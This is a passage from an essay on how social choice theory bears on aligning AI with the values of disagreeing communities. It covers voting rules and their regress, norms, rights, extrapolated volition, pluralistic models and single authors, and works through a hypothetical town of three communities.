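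Others think preferences are the wrong thing to combine. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), want AI systems to follow norms that suit their social roles, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people concerned agree on. For instance, a good librarian will help a reader find a book that most of the town dislikes, and the townspeople may still agree that librarians should do this.

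In a talk called *Alignment is social*, Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and economics, similarly argues that human societies get people to behave well by developing shared judgments about which behaviour is acceptable, rather than by giving them the same preferences or average ones. These judgments develop through informal customs and through institutions such as courts.

Norms handle hostile preferences better, because a wish to humiliate C gives a librarian no reason to act. But the librarian's role developed over a long time, and people have had only a few years to develop one for a chatbot that acts as tutor, doctor and confidant to the same person. If the three communities disagree about what a good tutor says about religion, they still need a way to settle the norm.

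### Who decides how to decide

Seth Baum (not the Baum who wrote with Steingrüber) thinks the moral basis for combining society's views is weak. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) argues that society has no single aggregate view for designers to find. Designers have to decide whose views to include (standing), how to identify those views (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). Different decisions give different results, and designers can't settle all of them by vote, because they would first have to choose who votes and what voting rule to use.

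Suppose the hundred people try to choose their own rule from three candidates.

| Rule | Result | Utility for A | Utility for B | Utility for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | always a | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Borda rule | always d | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Proportional lottery | a, b and c in proportion | 0.58 | 0.355 | 0.18 |

If everyone ranks the rules by what they would get under each, A prefers majority rule while B and C prefer the Borda rule. A majority vote then picks majority rule, by 55 to 45. But if they choose by the Borda rule, it gets 145 points and majority rule gets 110. Each of these two rules selects itself, so a vote on which rule to use leaves people disputing how to hold that vote.

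Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem. A procedure that treats people as free and equal already contains moral assumptions, which some of the people affected may reject. Baum reaches a similar conclusion with Slavkovik in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025). They argue that combining people's opinions can't replace moral judgment and only moves it elsewhere, often where people can't easily see it.

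The choice of electorate is at least as important. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum points out that someone could change the result by changing the population, through fertility policy or genocide. If the rule counted only the people who were left, those who committed a genocide would gain influence over the result. Baum suggests that designers might consider alternatives to social choice.

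The regress is a real problem, but it isn't special to voting. If a company or a group of experts writes a model's values, people can ask who chose them. People can also disagree about which rule is best and still agree that one rule is worse than another. All hundred people in this example prefer the Borda rule to the proportional lottery, so they can reject the lottery without settling anything else. Gabriel, following Sen, similarly treats the design of voting rules as an art, in which people can discuss the strengths and weaknesses of proposals even if none is perfect.

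### People and animals without a vote

Small children, future people and animals can't take part in any of these votes. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that other people could represent children and animals, since developers can't easily ask them what they prefer. This may work for children, but the result can depend heavily on who chooses the representative. Suppose the hundred adults have 20 children and one trustee casts all the children's votes. In a vote between a and d, d wins by 65 to 55 if the trustee favours d, and a wins by 75 to 45 if the trustee favours a.

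No one knows how many future people there will be. If they far outnumber people alive today, giving everyone one vote would let the representatives of future people outvote everyone living. If future people have no votes, they depend on how much living people care about them, and Gabriel expects that concern to weaken for people in the distant future. He thinks it is better to start from the principle that future people matter in their own right.

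Principles probably also suit animals better than votes do. A representative can't find out how a pig ranks a set of options, but developers can adopt a rule against helping people torture pigs. People will disagree about how far such a rule should go, for instance whether it should stop the model from giving pork recipes. The pigs' interests will also count only as much as the people who write the rule allow.

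### Rights, discussion and revision

Human rights could limit what a vote can decide. If answer a violated the rights of C's members, the developers would remove it before counting, and d would then beat b by 70 votes to 30. Gabriel thinks human rights may have broad enough support for this role, because people accept them for different reasons. Some believe life is sacred, while others see rights as a contract between citizens and the state or as a proven way to reduce harm. He also argues that oppressive practices may call for limits on AI even where most people in a society support those practices.

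Human rights offer a model only limited guidance, however. The right to protection from violence has wide support but doesn't help much with most requests. Rights to goods such as health care would help with more of them but have less support. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat people, so it isn't obvious what they require of a chatbot.

People may also agree on the wording of a principle without agreeing on what it means. Gabriel discusses a survey by Jobin and others of 84 sets of AI guidelines, which found growing agreement on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but large differences in what the guideline writers meant by them. Companies produced the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little representation. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that people who disagree deeply may agree only on rules too minimal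 to guide a model. Developers who then fill in the rest may again be imposing values.

Another way to limit a majority is to imagine people choosing principles without knowing who they will be, which Rawls called choosing behind a veil of ignorance. Someone with a 55 percent chance of being in A, 30 percent of being in B and 15 percent of being in C would expect a utility of 0.58 from a and 0.60 from d, so d is better on average and safer. If d gave a utility of only 0.5, a would have the higher average but carry a 15 percent risk of getting nothing, and a cautious person and a gambler might choose differently. Gabriel tentatively suggests that people behind the veil would favour safety, opportunities for human control and special concern for the worst-off.

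Discussion before a vote can correct mistaken beliefs, and it forces people to give reasons that others might accept. People will find it harder to defend "We want C to feel unwelcome" in front of C than to express it with a click. But discussion favours people who are confident, fluent and have time to attend, so a developer who relies on it may replace one imbalance with another.

Regularly revising the rule is probably the best practical reply to the regress. People don't need to prove that a rule is the right one if they can try it, see who loses and change it. But the people who benefit from a rule may control the process for changing it. A model may also influence the people who will later judge it. If a town has spent ten years getting answer a from a model, its next vote won't be an independent check on the first. Revision also comes too late for some mistakes, such as helping someone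 commit a murder.

### Whether people would agree in the end

Some people hope that enough knowledge and reflection would resolve most of these disagreements. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should follow the wishes humanity would have if people were better informed, quicker thinkers and closer to their own ideals, and that it should act only where those wishes agree. The proposal addresses uninformed and perhaps hostile preferences because it doesn't take people's present wishes as final.

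In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind but were giving their own opinions, reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would end up agreeing. They point out that Christians believe in an individual soul while Buddhists deny that one exists, and that people understand fairness as equal shares, help for those in need, reward for effort or respect for rank. More education and time haven't made such differences disappear.

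Leibo and colleagues compare society to a patchwork quilt, an image they take from the philosopher Richard Rorty. The patches are communities with different values, and conventions and institutions stitch them together. Drivers with nothing else in common obey the same traffic laws, and members of opposing parties can pass laws in the same parliament. The researchers would therefore ask how people can live together instead of how to align AI with human values.

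The evidence doesn't settle which side is right. Lasting disagreement shows that people haven't converged under real conditions, but Yudkowsky's claim is about ideal ones. Nobody can observe those conditions, so a developer who relies on convergence has to trust a prediction of what people would think. Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't need complete agreement, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that its more careful versions treat uncertainty as a reason for caution. Even so, if C's members would still want c after any amount of reflection, an AI that acts only on agreement can't tell the town what to do. Seth Baum counts coherent extrapolated volition as a form of social choice, which means its designers must still decide whose wishes to extrapolate and how to combine them.

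Leibo and colleagues treat standards of evidence as just as dependent on culture as other norms, which goes further than their argument requires. A developer can accept that people will always disagree about fairness and still want the model to say that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Local conventions can also be stable and unjust. Leibo and colleagues mention the US government's enforcement of school desegregation as a case where people obeyed a law they disliked. Segregation had been an established local practice, and respect for local norms alone would have left it in place.

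### One shared model or many

If people won't converge, it may be better to stop looking for one set of values. Leibo and colleagues recommend many specialised systems, built on four ideas:

- Developers give each system more information about its setting, such as the region and the user's role.
- Communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- Systems keep adjusting as people approve or disapprove of their behaviour.
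- Users, app developers, platforms and regulators share control, so that no single body decides everything.

They argue that a single model for every setting has to be bland, because its developers must choose behaviour that suits the least forgiving setting. A mildly rude joke may be fine from an assistant for comedy writers but not from a company's technical support. This is a strong argument about tone, and it also applies to some religious and cultural differences. However, adapting to each setting reduces privacy, because the system needs a lot of information about the people there.

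Separate models also spread power. Peter and Devlin see alignment as a way for a few rich institutions to decide which of the internet's many views a model repeats and which it suppresses. With separate models, one company's mistake would affect fewer people, and a community could try something the majority dislikes.

Conitzer and colleagues are more cautious. They compare the choice between one AI system and several to a group going out to dinner, which can split up if a minority would hate the restaurant. Developers could form the groups in advance, for instance by country, or collect feedback first and group people by what they want. But splitting up may separate people who could have shared a system, and a national government may need one system for all its citizens. Models with different goals could also come into conflict, so Conitzer and colleagues would prefer to avoid models with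 competing goals if possible.

A faction can still take control of a community's own model, and a teenager in C who doubts the faith may then be worse off than if everyone used the same bland model. A right to use other models would help, but only if the teenager knows about them and can use them safely.

Even a patchwork of models adapted for different communities needs some common rules. Leibo and colleagues would let the provider of a shared base model keep basic safety limits while other developers adapt the rest. Someone must then decide which limits are basic. Nearly everyone may accept a limit on helping with serious violence, but if the limits also cover what a model may say about marriage, communities will again be arguing over how one shared model should behave.

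### The case for a single author

Given these difficulties, a company might reasonably prefer to have one person or a small team write its model's values. A group that votes on each rule separately can contradict itself even if every member is consistent. This can happen when three drafters vote on three statements.

| Statement | Drafter 1 | Drafter 2 | Drafter 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
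| The model should answer any medical question that a doctor would answer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A doctor would answer this question | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model should answer this question | Yes | No | No | No |

The majority accepts both reasons for answering but refuses to answer. Conitzer and colleagues note that social choice theory also offers ways to prevent such inconsistencies, but a single author can avoid them just by reading through the draft.

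Applying the principles also requires judgment. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites evidence that in a substantial share of preference data, the principles either conflict or don't favour any response. A thousand people may agree on honesty and kindness without having considered what to tell a dying man who asks whether his children will manage. An author who understands the reasons for the principles can apply them more consistently than a crowd that agreed only on their wording.

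The argument from safety is strongest where one mistake could do great harm. An organised bloc shouldn't be able to vote away a rule against helping to build biological weapons, and a developer may have to correct a dangerous behaviour before it can consult anyone. These are reasons for a developer to keep a veto on safety, but not for one person to decide how a model discusses marriage, since a slower process would do little harm there.

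A named author is also easier to hold to account than a thousand volunteers, but only if someone can demand an explanation and then remove the author, change the text or impose a penalty. If users can do none of these, they know who decided but have no power over the decision. Authors also belong to communities themselves, and a careful, well-meaning member of community A may think that a is so obviously sensible that it never seems to need defending.

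Steingrüber and Baum expect that a mix of expertise and public participation will often work best. For example, developers could ask the public which considerations matter, then let experts add any that people missed or veto some. A fair procedure could also appoint a single author. The hundred people might elect an editor for two years and keep the power to dismiss them. If a simple majority were enough, A could elect one of its own members and still get answer a. Requiring support from every community would prevent that, but it would also let C's 15 members block every candidate.
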